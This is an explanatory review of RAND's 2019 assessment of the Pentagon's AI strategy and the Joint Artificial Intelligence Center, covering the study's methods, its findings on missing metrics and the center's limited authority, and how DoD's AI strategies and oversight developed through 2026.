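# Danielle Tarraf's 2019 RAND assessment of the Pentagon's AI strategy and its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center

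## Who asked for the study and how RAND carried it out

*The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, by Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues (2019), assesses how ready the US Department of Defense (DoD) was to use artificial intelligence (AI) across the whole department. Congress had called for such a study in a 2018 law, and the director of the Pentagon's new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) commissioned it from the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization. RAND published it on December 17, 2019, according to Defense News' *Does the Pentagon have a coherent strategy for AI?* The 24 authors found that DoD's AI strategy was ambitious but had no baselines or metrics to judge it by, and that JAIC, which led the strategy, had neither the powers nor the assured funding to carry it out.

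Danielle Tarraf, a senior information scientist at RAND, was the study's principal investigator and lead author. According to her speaker biography for Government Executive, she trained as a control theorist (control theory is the mathematics of keeping a system on a desired course), earned her doctorate at MIT and taught at Johns Hopkins before moving to RAND, where she worked for several defense sponsors. Her team had expertise in machine learning, game theory, software engineering, military purchasing, organizational change and personnel.

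### The center, the strategy and the law

Authority in DoD is split. The Office of the Secretary of Defense (OSD), the civilian headquarters staff, can write policy for the whole department. The services below it (the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps) hold their own budgets and run most of their own programs. An OSD office can therefore publish a department-wide plan without controlling most of the money needed to carry it out. In the years before the study, Congress had been moving power over purchasing back toward the service chiefs, as the trade news site Breaking Defense noted in its December 2019 report on RAND's findings.

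The idea for a central AI body came from the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers from business, universities and nonprofits. GovAI's *JAIC* recounts that in October 2016 the board recommended a centralized and well-resourced organization for applied AI research. Deputy Secretary of Defense Patrick Shanahan created the JAIC in a memorandum on June 27, 2018. He put it under the department's chief information officer, Dana Deasy, and told it to speed up the delivery of AI, spread its effect across the department and synchronize the department's AI work, according to Covington's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2018). The services and agencies had to coordinate with the center on any AI initiative above $15 million a year. Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018) overstated this requirement by describing it as oversight of almost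 all their AI efforts. Deasy (2018), in *Department of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structure Investments and Applications*, told a House subcommittee that December that coordination did not mean control over how the services ran or funded their projects.

Patrick Shanahan also approved DoD's first AI strategy in June 2018. The strategy is classified, but the department released a public summary on February 12, 2019, as FedScoop's *Pentagon unveils strategy for military adoption of artificial intelligence* (2019) reported. President Trump had signed an executive order on American leadership in AI the day before. In the summary, DoD promised to deliver AI tools for key missions, spread them across the department, train a workforce, work with allies and partners, and lead in military ethics and AI safety. DoD named the JAIC as the focal point for this work.

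Congress, meanwhile, had issued its own instructions in Section 238 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2019, the annual defense policy law, which the president signed on August 13, 2018. Section 238 required the Secretary of Defense to name one senior official to coordinate the department's AI work. Subsection (e) gave that official a year to study the state of AI and report to the defense committees, after consulting experts in DoD, other agencies, universities and industry. Congress wanted a review of advances in AI and of the department's "competitiveness" in it, and recommendations on organization, talent, investment, data standards, dealings with other agencies and new legislation.

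Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's first director (no relation to the deputy secretary), asked RAND for the study in December 2018. He did not become the senior official described in the law until October 2019, after the interviews were over. That may be why Tarraf and colleagues describe their work as a study "in the spirit of" section 238(e). DoD also asked Congress for more time, and the deadline moved from August 13 to November 26, 2019, which left the team about nine months of effective working time.

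### Narrowing the question

On January 11, 2019, Tarraf's team met the congressional staffers who had drafted the section. The staffers said they wanted an inward look at whether DoD was set up to be a good builder and buyer of AI, not the comparison with China and Russia that the word "competitiveness" suggests. The sponsor gave the same guidance. The staffers already had plenty of reports on AI technologies and did not want another, though they would welcome some "myth busting." They also asked for an approach that others could reuse for other technologies. DoD's recent nuclear and cyber posture reviews were of little use as templates because they had dealt heavily with threats and rivals.

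The choice was sensible for a nine-month study. The result shows that DoD was badly placed relative to its own ambitions, but because of that choice it doesn't show whether DoD was worse placed than the Chinese military.

The sponsor also excluded ethics from the study because the Defense Innovation Board was already drafting principles for the military use of AI, which it approved on October 31, 2019. RAND treated safety as a matter of testing and did not address which uses of AI the department should refuse.

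Tarraf and colleagues assumed, from the wording of the law and the board's advice, that AI would transform DoD and that the department should therefore be scaling it, moving from demonstrations and pilots to deployment everywhere. They stated this assumption openly, but it also limited the study because they did not ask whether a handful of well-chosen uses would serve better. Breaking Defense praised RAND's independence and depth but observed that it was not known for challenging the premises of DoD's questions.

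### The framework and the evidence

The RAND team examined how well DoD was positioned to build or buy, test, field and sustain AI at scale. They called this the department's posture and divided it into six dimensions.

| Dimension | What the team looked at |
|---|---|
| Organization | Vision, strategy and resources; who holds which mandates and authorities |
| Advancement | Research, prototypes, and verification, validation, testing and evaluation (VVT&E), the work of showing that a system does what it should, safely |
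| Adoption | Buying, fielding and maintaining systems; rewriting doctrine and procedures to suit them |
| Innovation | Internal culture; routes for bringing in outside ideas and people |
| Data | Data as a resource, the rules for its use, and the storage and computing behind it |
| Talent | The skills DoD needs, and how it recruits, keeps and promotes people who have them |

Only the data dimension is specific to AI, so the framework is reusable, as the staffers wanted. The team merged advancement with adoption when presenting the findings because AI developers train a system, field it, and retrain it as conditions change, which does not fit a model where research ends and then purchasing begins.

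Most of the evidence came from 102 interviews: 59 in DoD, nine elsewhere in the federal government, 25 in industry and nine in universities. The industry interviews included Amazon, Microsoft, Palantir, Boeing and Lockheed Martin, as well as three investment banks and two hospitals. The team thought the banks' range of AI uses was comparable to DoD's, and the hospitals, like DoD, had inherited a mix of computer systems from many contractors. The report's main text gives April 3, 2019, as the start of the government interviews, but its methods appendix gives February 27. The earlier date fits better with *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, in which Shanahan (2019) told a Senate subcommittee on March 12 that RAND had finished an initial round of data collection across DoD.

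The 102 interviews were loosely structured conversations of about an hour, and interviewers were free to follow whatever came up. Each interview concentrated on one or two of the six dimensions, so the evidence on any single point comes from a fraction of the total. Tarraf and colleagues acknowledge that access shaped the sample. They would have liked more companies, especially defense contractors, and they did not interview the intelligence agencies, the national laboratories or other federally funded research centers. The list of affiliations includes only one combatant command (the commands that run military operations), Transportation Command, and Google is missing from the technology firms.

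The interviewers did not record the meetings. At least two of them attended each one, one to take notes, and they promised not to name or quote anyone or attribute remarks even to an organization. This was meant to encourage candor and probably did. But outsiders have no transcripts to check, and they cannot tell whether a given complaint about the JAIC came from a military service with a budget to defend or from the JAIC's own staff, who were also interviewed.

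The notes filled several hundred pages. The team sorted them with Dedoose, a program for tagging text by theme, in three passes:

1. The main interviewer marked the passages that bore on each dimension, with two extra headings for what people meant by "AI" and for remarks about legislation.
2. The person leading a dimension went through all of its passages and tagged them more finely, by question and by whether the speaker was describing what DoD did, what other organizations did, or what DoD ought to do.
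3. The leads wrote free-form memos on themes that the scheme had not caught.

The authors write that because one person did all the fine tagging for each dimension, they did not have to worry about coders disagreeing. But without a second coder, they could not see how far a theme depended on who was reading the notes. Having two people tag even a sample would have shown this.

After the tagging, the researchers made what they call "informed judgments," and they openly acknowledge how many they made. They always treated recurring themes as important but sometimes kept a point that few people had raised. They also rejected some popular opinions. For example, many interviewees equated testing AI with testing software, and the team disagreed on technical grounds. The team also had to decide which lessons from banks or technology firms would apply to a military. Interviewees often agreed about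 the obstacles but often disagreed about the remedies, sometimes within the same office, so the diagnosis is better supported than the recommendations.

The report rarely gives the number of interviews in which a view came up, which makes it harder to judge how widely the view was shared. It does give counts for views on its three classes of AI use: enterprise AI for business functions such as finance, mission-support AI for analysts and planners, and operational AI in weapon systems. In 15 interviews, people with technical backgrounds said enterprise AI was closest to deployment and operational AI furthest away. In three interviews, they saw easy gains in all three classes.

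The team supplemented the interviews with six historical case studies, covering AI in DoD, software development in DoD, the department's posture for cyber, the "offset strategy" (countering an adversary's numbers with technology), drones, and Big Safari (an Air Force office that quickly modifies aircraft for special missions). It collected suggestions from RAND colleagues and chose among them based on judgment and available time. It did not compare the cases with one another because it considered them too different and had no theory at the outset to test on them. The cases can therefore illustrate points but cannot show that one way of organizing a new technology works better than another.

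Finally, the team used raw data from the Pentagon's budget office to review DoD's AI investments in the fiscal 2019 and 2020 budget requests. RAND did not release the annex containing the review's methods, findings and recommendations. The omission matters because much of the public argument is about money and who controls it. It also left room for confusion. Breaking Defense treated $15 million as the public report's only figure for AI activity, but the number appears to be the threshold above which the services had to coordinate a project with the JAIC.

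### The verdict

Despite "some positive signs," Tarraf and colleagues judged DoD's posture in AI to be "significantly challenged across all dimensions of our assessment." Data were often missing, and existing data were hard to trace, understand, obtain or combine. DoD had no clear way to develop AI specialists or keep track of those it had, and such specialists were in high demand. Testing methods were "nowhere close" to ensuring that AI would perform safely, especially in systems where a failure could kill. In FedScoop's *Pentagon lacks tools, support to scale AI, says RAND report*, Tarraf said that many applications for such systems "are not ready yet for prime time."

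The team also offered a rule of thumb that money invested from 2019 on could lead to large-scale deployment of enterprise AI within five years, most mission-support AI in five to ten years, and most operational AI in more than ten years.

"Significantly challenged" is a verbal judgment that isn't tied to a scale. *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2021), a research brief on the same study, called DoD "poorly positioned" across all dimensions, which sounds harsher, though there was no new evidence. Neither phrase gives a later assessor a baseline for measuring change, which is awkward because the report faults DoD's strategy for lacking baselines.

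### The sponsor's interest

The JAIC's director hired RAND to do the study. RAND's central recommendation was that DoD match authority and resources to the mission of scaling AI, and one of the two ways it proposed to do this would give the JAIC new powers. Breaking Defense attached "a word of caution" to its story for this reason, and noted that Congress had not said who should write the study.

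The sponsor's own testimony strengthens the worry. In March 2019 Shanahan told senators that the JAIC would take on a greater role in the services' AI programs "when properly resourced." Deasy had used the same words in the House ten days before RAND began work. The center's leaders thus held a version of RAND's conclusion before the first interview. Shanahan also said that the JAIC had commissioned RAND "to support our analysis," an odd way to describe an independent assessment. The RAND institute that did the work is a federally funded research center, and OSD, the JAIC's parent, is one of its sponsors. When the report came out, Deasy welcomed it as a "thorough and thoughtful critique."

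None of this shows that the sponsor distorted the findings, and several of them were uncomfortable for him. The team wrote that the JAIC had no five-year plan, that its mission was too vague to build one on, and that people inside and outside DoD could not say what the center was for. RAND's other governance option would have left the JAIC's director chairing a council that he did not control. Deasy and General Shanahan had both told Congress that the center could not direct the services' AI spending, so that finding does not depend on anonymous interviews. The sponsor's interest matters mainly for the recommendation that the JAIC, or a similar body, should have the powers it lacked. The team based that recommendation on what industry executives had told it about centralizing and on its own judgment.

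Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's top acquisition official until January 2017, reviewed the draft from outside RAND, and three RAND colleagues reviewed it internally. The acknowledgments also thank two of the three, Laura Werber and Philip Anton, for helping with the study, Werber with the methods for analyzing interviews. Kendall and the third internal reviewer, Osonde Osoba, had no acknowledged part in the work. Kendall knew the subject well, but his career at the Pentagon had been in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, which would gain from a stronger center.

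## A strategy without baselines or metrics

The first organizational problem Tarraf and colleagues listed was that DoD had no good way to tell whether its AI strategy was working. It lacked baselines (measurements of how things stand before a change) and metrics (defined quantities for judging progress). The strategy's public summary contained a vision of AI that would "transform all functions of the Department positively," a focal point for the effort (the JAIC), and activities such as piloting promising uses and building shared tools, but no quantifiable measure of value or success.

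The RAND team gave two reasons for measuring progress. Measurement shows the people in charge how far they have come and helps them keep their expectations realistic. It also helps sustain funding, because changing a large institution takes years, and leaders inside and outside DoD are more likely to keep supporting the work if they can see what it has achieved so far.

The gap in baselines and metrics was real but probably narrower than Tarraf and colleagues' wording suggests. They cited only the unclassified summary of the strategy. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later assessed the classified strategy as well. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that the two documents together set milestones and performance measures for some activities but not for others. Tarraf and colleagues also wrote that they could not rule out that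 suitable metrics already existed somewhere in DoD.

### The services' annexes

DoD had ordered the services to write their own annexes to the strategy. The Army, Air Force and Marine Corps had done so by the time of the study. The Army and Air Force had published theirs, but neither included a measure of progress. The Army divided its annex into goals, methods and means, and left further detail to a later integration plan. The Air Force chose five areas of work: lowering technical barriers, treating data as an asset, widening access to AI, developing its workforce and cooperating with outside partners.

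They were also heading in very different directions. The Army concentrated on operational AI, the class that the RAND team thought furthest from use at scale, while the Air Force wanted to lay foundations first. (The Air Force has since put more stress on delivery. In the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, Secretary Troy Meink promised to move from "deliberate experimentation" to "enterprise-wide operationalization.")

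GAO found a likely reason for both problems. The deputy secretary's September 2018 memo told the services to submit annexes but did not specify what to put in them, and a Navy official said the services had received no other guidance. An Army official told GAO that performance measures normally go into the orders that carry out a strategy, which is a fair answer if the orders do contain them. Marine Corps officials said their AI work was not yet mature enough for milestones and measures, but baselines, at least, should be recorded before the work has changed anything.

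### Turning "scale AI" into a plan

The remedy is in two recommendations, which the team numbered T-1, for the JAIC, and T-2, for a central AI organization in each service. Each body should write a five-year road map with baselines and metrics, though DoD would first have to clarify what the service organizations were for. For the JAIC, the work would go roughly as follows:

1. Replace the broad mission of scaling AI with a precise objective that is ambitious but achievable in five years.
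2. Decide which aspects of progress to assess, pick metrics for them and measure the starting point.
3. Divide the plan into one-year goals, so that early successes can persuade leaders and failures show up while there is still time to change course.
4. Track more than the technology: how widely people use it, what effect it has, and whether infrastructure, training and the supply of AI specialists are keeping up.
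5. Choose projects and request budgets that serve the objective. Industry interviewees had described unconnected "pet projects" as a common way to fail.

The objective would stay the same, but the plan for reaching it could change. The team expected other road maps to follow the first and suggested that it might be appropriate to review the JAIC's performance when the first one ended.

Predictive maintenance is a good example because the JAIC was already working on it with Special Operations Command. It uses sensor readings and repair records to forecast which parts are about to fail. Suppose the objective is to halve, within five years, the number of days a fleet of 200 helicopters loses to unexpected breakdowns. These numbers are invented.

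| What to measure | Start | Goal for year one | Goal for year five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology: share of part failures that the tool predicts | 0% | 50% | 80% |
| Adoption: helicopters whose crews use the tool | 0 | 50 | 200 |
| Impact: days lost per year by each helicopter with the tool | 30 | 25 | 15 |
| Infrastructure: helicopters with usable digital repair records | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Talent: maintenance units with a trained data specialist | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

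After a year, the 50 helicopters with the tool have lost 24 days each, which beats the goal of 25. Without the baseline of 30, nobody could tell whether 24 was an improvement. But suppose the other 150 helicopters, which also started at 30, lost 27 days each because spare parts arrived faster. Then half of the six-day improvement had nothing to do with AI, but anyone with only the baseline would credit the tool with all of it. Tarraf and colleagues did not ask for the comparison group needed to catch this error.

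The choice of metric matters too, as an example elsewhere in the report shows. Lisa Porter, a senior Pentagon research official, had told Congress that commercial search tools favor precision (the share of retrieved items that are relevant) over recall (the share of all relevant items that are retrieved). An analyst looking for missile launchers in satellite images needs high recall, because they would rather get false alarms than miss a launcher. A vendor could therefore meet an impressive target on a metric that doesn't suit the military's needs.

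The team left such choices to the JAIC and suggested only one objective: to scale enterprise AI across DoD while building the data, infrastructure and culture that other uses would need. This is narrower than "scale AI," but it still includes no number and would need more work to meet the team's own standard of precision.

### How strong the case for measuring is

Much of the argument came from the 25 industry interviews. Companies said they judged AI by return on investment, cost savings, revenue and new business. Only two interviewees stressed the need for a baseline, and one suggested adoption as a metric. But the case for a baseline hardly depends on how many people raised it, since no one can tell whether a process has become faster without knowing its old speed.

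The companies' methods may not carry over to DoD. DoD has no revenue, and Tarraf and colleagues noted that even cost savings might not motivate its offices, because an office that spends less than its budget may get less the next year. DoD would therefore struggle to use a company's usual financial measures and would have to rely on things like readiness or the quality of decisions, which are harder to quantify.

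The best historical evidence is the Speech Understanding Program, which the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the department's funder of high-risk research, began in 1971. The researchers expected five years of funding and then five more. They demonstrated three systems in 1976, but they and DARPA's administrators disagreed about whether the systems had met the performance criteria, because nobody had fully specified the test at the start. The program did have criteria, so the lesson goes a little beyond the recommendation. The two sides also have to agree in advance on how to measure the result.

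Metrics win leaders' support, the team's second reason for measuring, only when the results are good. In an earlier case from the same history, a government advisory committee in 1966 compared machine translation with a baseline of human translators and found that the research had not delivered the hoped-for gains in accuracy, speed or cost. That finding added to the disappointment that led to years of reduced funding for AI research. This is no reason to avoid metrics, but an office whose budget depends on them will be tempted to choose flattering ones.

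The drone case is weaker evidence for setting measurable goals than it appears. DoD's fleet grew from 167 unmanned aircraft in 2002 to more than 7,000 in 2011. But the team drew its lesson about clear, measurable goals from a task force set up in 2008 to speed surveillance equipment to Iraq and Afghanistan, and from the rise in round-the-clock drone patrols from 33 to 65. That task force cannot explain growth that had begun six years earlier. Even for the patrols, the team wrote only that such goals "would likely have aided" the expansion, alongside the pressures of war. The main text drops this caution and uses the case to support a general statement that measurable goals make success more likely. Two wars and the task force's $12 billion in spending by 2013 (not all of it on drones) could account for much of the increase. The number of patrols also measures how much surveillance the military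 supplied, not what commanders learned from it.

The case studies also show the risk of planning too much. In 1983 DARPA launched the Strategic Computing Program to build machines that could see, hear, talk, plan and reason, and tied its basic research to specific military applications. The program increased funding and trained more AI specialists, but its technical goals were far too ambitious. Tarraf and colleagues concluded that DoD should not try to force progress by scheduling when immature technology will be ready. University researchers and staff at DoD's laboratories also told them that good metrics for basic research are hard to devise, and the team was unsure whether applied research was any easier. One-year goals therefore make most sense for deploying existing tools. A road map that imposed them on research could push scientists toward safe projects with quick results.

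### Enterprise AI first, and how the forecasts have fared

This is partly why the team wanted the JAIC to start with enterprise AI. Companies were already using similar products, so DoD could buy or adapt them. A failure in an office usually does less harm than one in combat. DoD would also have to organize its data and computing for this work, and every other use of AI would need that too. The team admitted that enterprise AI was a less exciting objective than operational AI but thought it had a better chance of success. The JAIC had recently begun one such project, to automate routine office tasks.

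Battlefield uses faced other technical barriers besides the lack of adequate testing methods. Deep learning, the technique behind most recent advances, was brittle and easy to fool. Commercial systems relied on connecting to a data center for retraining, which might be impossible in a war. Developers often had to handcraft a system for each application.

The team's rule of thumb implied large-scale deployment of enterprise AI by about 2024, most mission-support AI between 2024 and 2029, and most operational AI after 2029. The team acknowledged that individual systems might arrive sooner.

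The best recent figures come from Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told a House subcommittee in May that GenAI.mil, which gives staff access to commercial AI models, had more than 1.2 million users, about 40 percent of the department's three million military and civilian personnel. Those users had deployed more than 60,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. This is enterprise AI at scale by any ordinary standard, but the figures date from about a year and a half after the forecast window closed, and Stanley gave none for 2024. The platform also depends on general-purpose models that people can apply to many tasks with little tailoring, which removes one of the obstacles the team saw in 2019. The team had warned that breakthroughs in AI are hard to predict.

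The forecast for mission-support AI looks accurate so far. Project Maven, which began in 2017 as an effort to find objects of interest in drone video, has grown into the Maven Smart System, with more than 50,000 users. Stanley said that it and a companion data platform had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. This wide use in 2026 falls well within the forecast window of 2024 to 2029.

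It is too early to judge the forecast for operational AI. Stanley described semi-autonomous drone swarms that were still being tested, and he gave no count of weapons with AI built in. But Maven has blurred the line between operational AI and mission support. RAND's team classed it as mission support because it helps analysts, and the team expected such systems earlier partly because their failures would usually matter less than a weapon's. A tool that helps choose thousands of targets in a few weeks can do as much damage through its errors as many weapons can.

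Nobody can score these forecasts exactly, because the team never defined "at scale." Fifty thousand users are less than 2 percent of the department's personnel, but they may be a large share of the people who plan strikes.

### What DoD has measured since

In its 2022 review, GAO examined the main strategy and nine related strategies and plans, including those of the military services. All nine related documents contained goals, but only one had a full set of activities, milestones and performance measures, while the other eight had a partial set. None fully described the money and other resources required. GAO recommended, among other things, that DoD issue guidance with key performance indicators for AI.

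DoD did not have a complete list of its AI projects. The JAIC sent Congress what it called a baseline inventory in April 2021. Nextgov's *DOD's AI portfolio skews toward research, GAO reports* (2022) says the inventory left out classified projects and those funded from operations and maintenance accounts, and that JAIC officials could not estimate how many were missing. Operations and maintenance money pays for much of the military's daily running, so the inventory probably missed many tools already in use. Even a complete inventory would not have shown whether the projects worked. DoD also lacked a baseline for its AI workforce. In another review, reported by MeriTalk, GAO found that DoD could not say which positions required AI skills or whom to count in that workforce.

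The Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023) replaced the 2018 strategy. It listed five outcomes, such as better awareness of the battlefield and more efficient business operations, and six goals, including better data and more digital talent. None had a baseline or a numerical target. The department gave its components 60 days to name the offices that would carry out the strategy and promised an annual review. It left performance indicators to be set later by the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which had absorbed the JAIC in 2022, and a council of senior officials.

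DoD was slow to develop metrics. The DoD Inspector General (2024) evaluated the CDAO's work on AI strategy and policy and found that the plan for carrying out the strategy was still a draft in June 2024. A working group with members from 44 DoD organizations had met twice that spring and was still developing metrics. The CDAO replied that it was already following the draft and that the lack of a formal plan had not held it back. It then supplied the final guidance, and the inspector general closed the recommendation.

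GAO's follow-up page for *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shows that GAO also closed its recommendation on performance indicators. GAO had asked for guidance that included the indicators, but it accepted the outcomes in the 2023 strategy and a process, in the 2024 guidance, for developing and assessing indicators. Neither auditor reported an indicator with a starting value. GAO had also recommended a road map with milestones for the Joint Common Foundation, the JAIC's shared platform for building AI. The CDAO confirmed in September 2025 that DoD had stopped supporting the platform and turned to alternatives, and GAO counts that recommendation as implemented too. An "implemented" status is therefore weak evidence that DoD now measures its progress.

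On January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026), as DoD now calls itself, issued an AI strategy with many more deadlines. The secretary gave the services, commands and agencies 30 days to choose at least three AI projects to speed up and 60 days to submit plans for hiring AI specialists. Seven "pace-setting projects" had six months to produce a first demonstration and had to report progress every month. The strategy also set a numerical target of being able to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release.

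The secretary told the CDAO to create metrics for deployment speed, the use of AI systems and their effect on missions, and said that future funding would depend mainly on the last two. This comes closer to what Tarraf and colleagues wanted than either earlier strategy did, particularly in measuring use and effect. But the memo contains no baselines and no five-year objective. It also requires no measure of how often the systems make mistakes, though the secretary wrote that the department must accept the risks of "imperfect alignment" for the sake of speed. Tying money to usage gives managers a reason to increase the number of users whether or not the tools help.

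Stanley's testimony four months later consisted mostly of figures for use and speed. He did not say whether a "user" of GenAI.mil worked with it daily or had logged in once. The department had trained only about one person for every 40 users. He reported a fourfold increase in users during Operation Epic Fury without giving the starting number. He also said that AI had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds" and, a page later, that it had cut the time needed to synchronize targeting from weeks to hours. These may be two different processes, but he did not define either or say how anyone had timed them.

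## What the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center was told to do and the powers it lacked

Even with good metrics, the JAIC's director could have done little about an Army or Navy AI program that was going badly. DoD had given the center a broad job and almost no power over the organizations that would have to do most of the work. The 2018 strategy assigned it four tasks:

- Deliver AI tools quickly for important missions, and use the results to guide later research.
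- Build a common technical foundation for the whole department, with shared data, reusable tools, standards and computing services.
- Coordinate planning and policy on AI, including ethics, safety, cybersecurity and work with other countries.
- Attract AI specialists who could advise the rest of DoD and help train its staff.

In the founding memo, Patrick Shanahan also told the JAIC's director to keep an account of DoD's AI initiatives to synchronize them. He left the development of new AI technology with the under secretary for research and engineering. RAND's team summarized the JAIC's job as a single mission, to scale AI and its impact across DoD.

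### How the $15 million rule worked

The memo "highly encouraged" the services and agencies to work with the JAIC on new AI initiatives, but it required them to coordinate only those above $15 million a year. Suppose the Navy plans to spend $20 million a year on software that identifies ships in satellite images, and the Air Force is already paying for something similar. The Navy must bring its plan to the JAIC, which can record it, point out the overlap and suggest that the two services share their data. If the Navy refuses, only someone higher up can overrule it. The JAIC has no directive authority, so it cannot order the Navy to change or stop the program, and it has no budget authority, so it cannot redirect or withhold the $20 million.

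The RAND team learned from several interviews in DoD that the center had neither power. The team wrote that the JAIC could catalogue AI activities, but that it was unclear how this would help to scale AI. The catalogue is more useful than that suggests, because it is needed for another of the team's recommendations, that the JAIC and other offices regularly review all of DoD's AI investments for gaps and for work worth redirecting.

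The list was hard to make because DoD had no settled way to decide what counted as an AI initiative. The team could not establish who made that decision or whether different parts of DoD made it in the same way. Budgets also did not show AI separately when it was a small part of something larger. For example, a $500 million radar program that spent $20 million on machine learning could be classed as an AI initiative above the threshold or as just a radar program. A service that wanted to avoid JAIC oversight had good reason to call it a radar program.

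The team recognized that a common definition of AI would not necessarily settle such cases. Everyone could agree that the radar contains AI and still disagree about how to count it. DoD also lacked a common definition. In their 2021 research brief, Tarraf and colleagues noted that the 2019 defense act alone cited as many as five definitions, and that their interviews revealed no consensus.

The JAIC's director became DoD's senior official for coordinating AI after the RAND team had drafted its report, but this would not have changed the finding because, according to Breaking Defense, the director could still give the services only "guidance."

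### Visibility, staff and money

The team also found that the JAIC lacked visibility, mainly in the sense that people inside and outside DoD did not know what the center was for or how it fitted in with the services. Interviewees in the chief information officer's organization, where the JAIC sat, had a clear vision of it, but the team could not tell from them how much the center was supposed to synchronize other organizations' programs. Elsewhere in the government, ideas of what it should be ranged from a center of excellence with a few specific jobs, such as testing standards, to a field agency with significant powers, and people sometimes disagreed within the same organization. One interviewee wanted AI to become a major force program, one of the top-level categories in the defense budget.

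Only four of the nine academic interviewees mentioned the JAIC. This is weak evidence that it was obscure, since the interviewers had not set out to ask about it. The center was also about a year old, and the academics' existing ties were with DARPA and the services' basic research offices.

One of only three industry interviewees who commented on the JAIC was puzzled that DoD presented the center as the face of its AI work. Money is a source of power in DoD, the interviewee reasoned, and the JAIC had no authority over budgets and only a small budget of its own.

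People in DoD were more enthusiastic about the common foundation than about the JAIC's own projects. They wanted many things from the foundation, including a library of shared algorithms, safe environments for trying out software, uniform rules on access to data, and help in getting approval to run new systems. Support for the projects, which included predictive maintenance and disaster relief, varied widely. The foundation was probably more popular because a shared platform would save everyone work, while a project mainly helped whichever organization the JAIC had chosen to work with. The foundation, which DoD later dropped, was also at an early stage, and people had not yet had much chance to be disappointed by it.

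Staffing was a simpler problem. When RAND began work in December 2018, the JAIC had a new director, a deputy and a small staff, mostly officers on loan from the services for six months, barely long enough to learn the job. At the time of the interviews, the JAIC expected 70 percent of its personnel to turn over.

The center was already addressing its staffing problems. It had secured 75 posts for fiscal 2020, 59 of them for civilians, and the next officers on loan would stay for a year. It had also hired a chief science officer, a chief technology officer and a chief of acquisitions. But many people were applying for policy jobs and very few for technical ones. Seventy-five posts were also few for a center that was supposed to keep track of the whole department, which had about 600 AI projects in 2018, according to Futurism.

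The RAND team wrote that it had "no basis to judge" whether the JAIC's funding was large enough. Its concern was how far ahead the center could count on that funding. Companies had told the team that changing a large organization takes a sizable commitment that lasts for years and generally grows, and the team saw no such commitment to the JAIC. The JAIC sponsored the study, yet the team could not determine whether the center could submit its own requests to DoD's budget process, which would have let it ask for money several years ahead.

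The JAIC's budget was growing. FedScoop reported that the center had started with $93 million and that DoD had requested $268 million for it for fiscal 2020. In June 2018, DoD had also told Congress that the center would cost an estimated $1.7 billion over several years. DoD had therefore looked beyond the next budget, but the estimate did not commit any funding.

In a statement quoted by FedScoop, Tarraf said that the center had neither the powers nor the resources for its job. Her team's report supports her claim about powers, but on resources it supports only the narrower claim that the JAIC could not rely on its funding for long enough.

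### Would a smaller job have been enough?

The team inferred that DoD itself had not worked out what the JAIC was for, so it did not think better publicity would clear up the confusion about the center. "The confusion might not be entirely on the part of the audience," it wrote.

The interviews only partly support this. The people closest to the JAIC had a clear vision of it, as one would expect if the trouble was poor communication. Others who disagreed about what the JAIC should be had not necessarily misunderstood it. A service official who wanted a center with minimal powers may have understood the existing plan and disliked it. The founding documents are better evidence. They made the JAIC responsible for synchronizing DoD's AI work without giving it the means to do so, a problem that better communication could not have solved.

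DoD could have closed this gap by giving the JAIC more power or by asking it to do less. The team's finding on authority rested on several stated premises, including that the JAIC had to be able to carry out every role in the strategy and the memo. Without that premise, the shortfall would be much smaller. A center that only wrote standards, ran a shared platform and gave advice would not need control over the services' budgets. It would also need fewer people, and its purpose would be easy to explain to professors and contractors. The team accepted that DoD might make "meaningful, if slower, progress" with this more modest role but thought it unlikely to be enough for rapid progress across the department.

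Even this smaller center would have had trouble getting data. Interviewees wanted the JAIC to use "carrots and sticks" to make DoD's offices share their data, but a center without authority could not penalize offices that refused. The team found that some staff held on to data because it gave them power or protected their work from oversight, while others worried about security breaches. A shared platform would therefore have required some power over the services, though far less than control of their budgets.

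Larger powers alone would not have been enough. A director who could stop a Navy program would still have had to decide which programs to stop, and the goal to "scale AI" was too vague to help much with that. A veto over programs also would not have changed DoD's culture, and Tarraf said in a statement published by ExecutiveGov that DoD would have to "fundamentally transform its culture into a data-enabled one."

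The JAIC changed its approach less than a year after the report came out. Lieutenant General Michael Groen, who took over from Jack Shanahan in 2020, introduced "JAIC 2.0," in which the center would look for pressing problems across DoD and then find technology to solve them. In the first version, he said, "we built technologies and then tried to find a market for them," according to C4ISRNET's *Congress wants to boost the prominence of Pentagon's AI center* (2020). His remark supports the team's view that the JAIC's problems were more fundamental than messaging. The center also had less need for directive authority once it was helping the services with their own problems, though it still needed to be able to buy things.

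### What Congress supplied in 2021

Deasy, the chief information officer, welcomed RAND's report but did not commit to any of its recommendations. He told the press that DoD would consider it alongside recent reports by two advisory bodies, the National Security Commission on AI and the Defense Innovation Board. He called fielding AI a "multi-generational task," which makes the JAIC's short funding horizon look even less suitable. A JAIC spokesman, Arlo Abrahamson, told MeriTalk that DoD had "not been standing still" and that it and Congress had already reached some of the same conclusions as RAND. He expected legislation and internal changes to help the JAIC fulfill its mandate in small steps.

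Congress took several of those steps in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021, which became law on January 1, 2021. AGORA's *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Subtitle C* (2021) and *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title VII, Section 808* reproduce the main provisions on the JAIC.

| What the JAIC lacked | What these provisions supplied |
|---|---|
| A direct line to DoD's leaders | The director reports to the Deputy Secretary for two years, or longer if the deputy so decides |
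| Authority to award its own contracts | The director can spend up to $75 million of each year's funds on new contracts, until October 1, 2025 |
| Access to the services' data | The Secretary has 180 days to issue regulations giving the director access to data and AI models across DoD |
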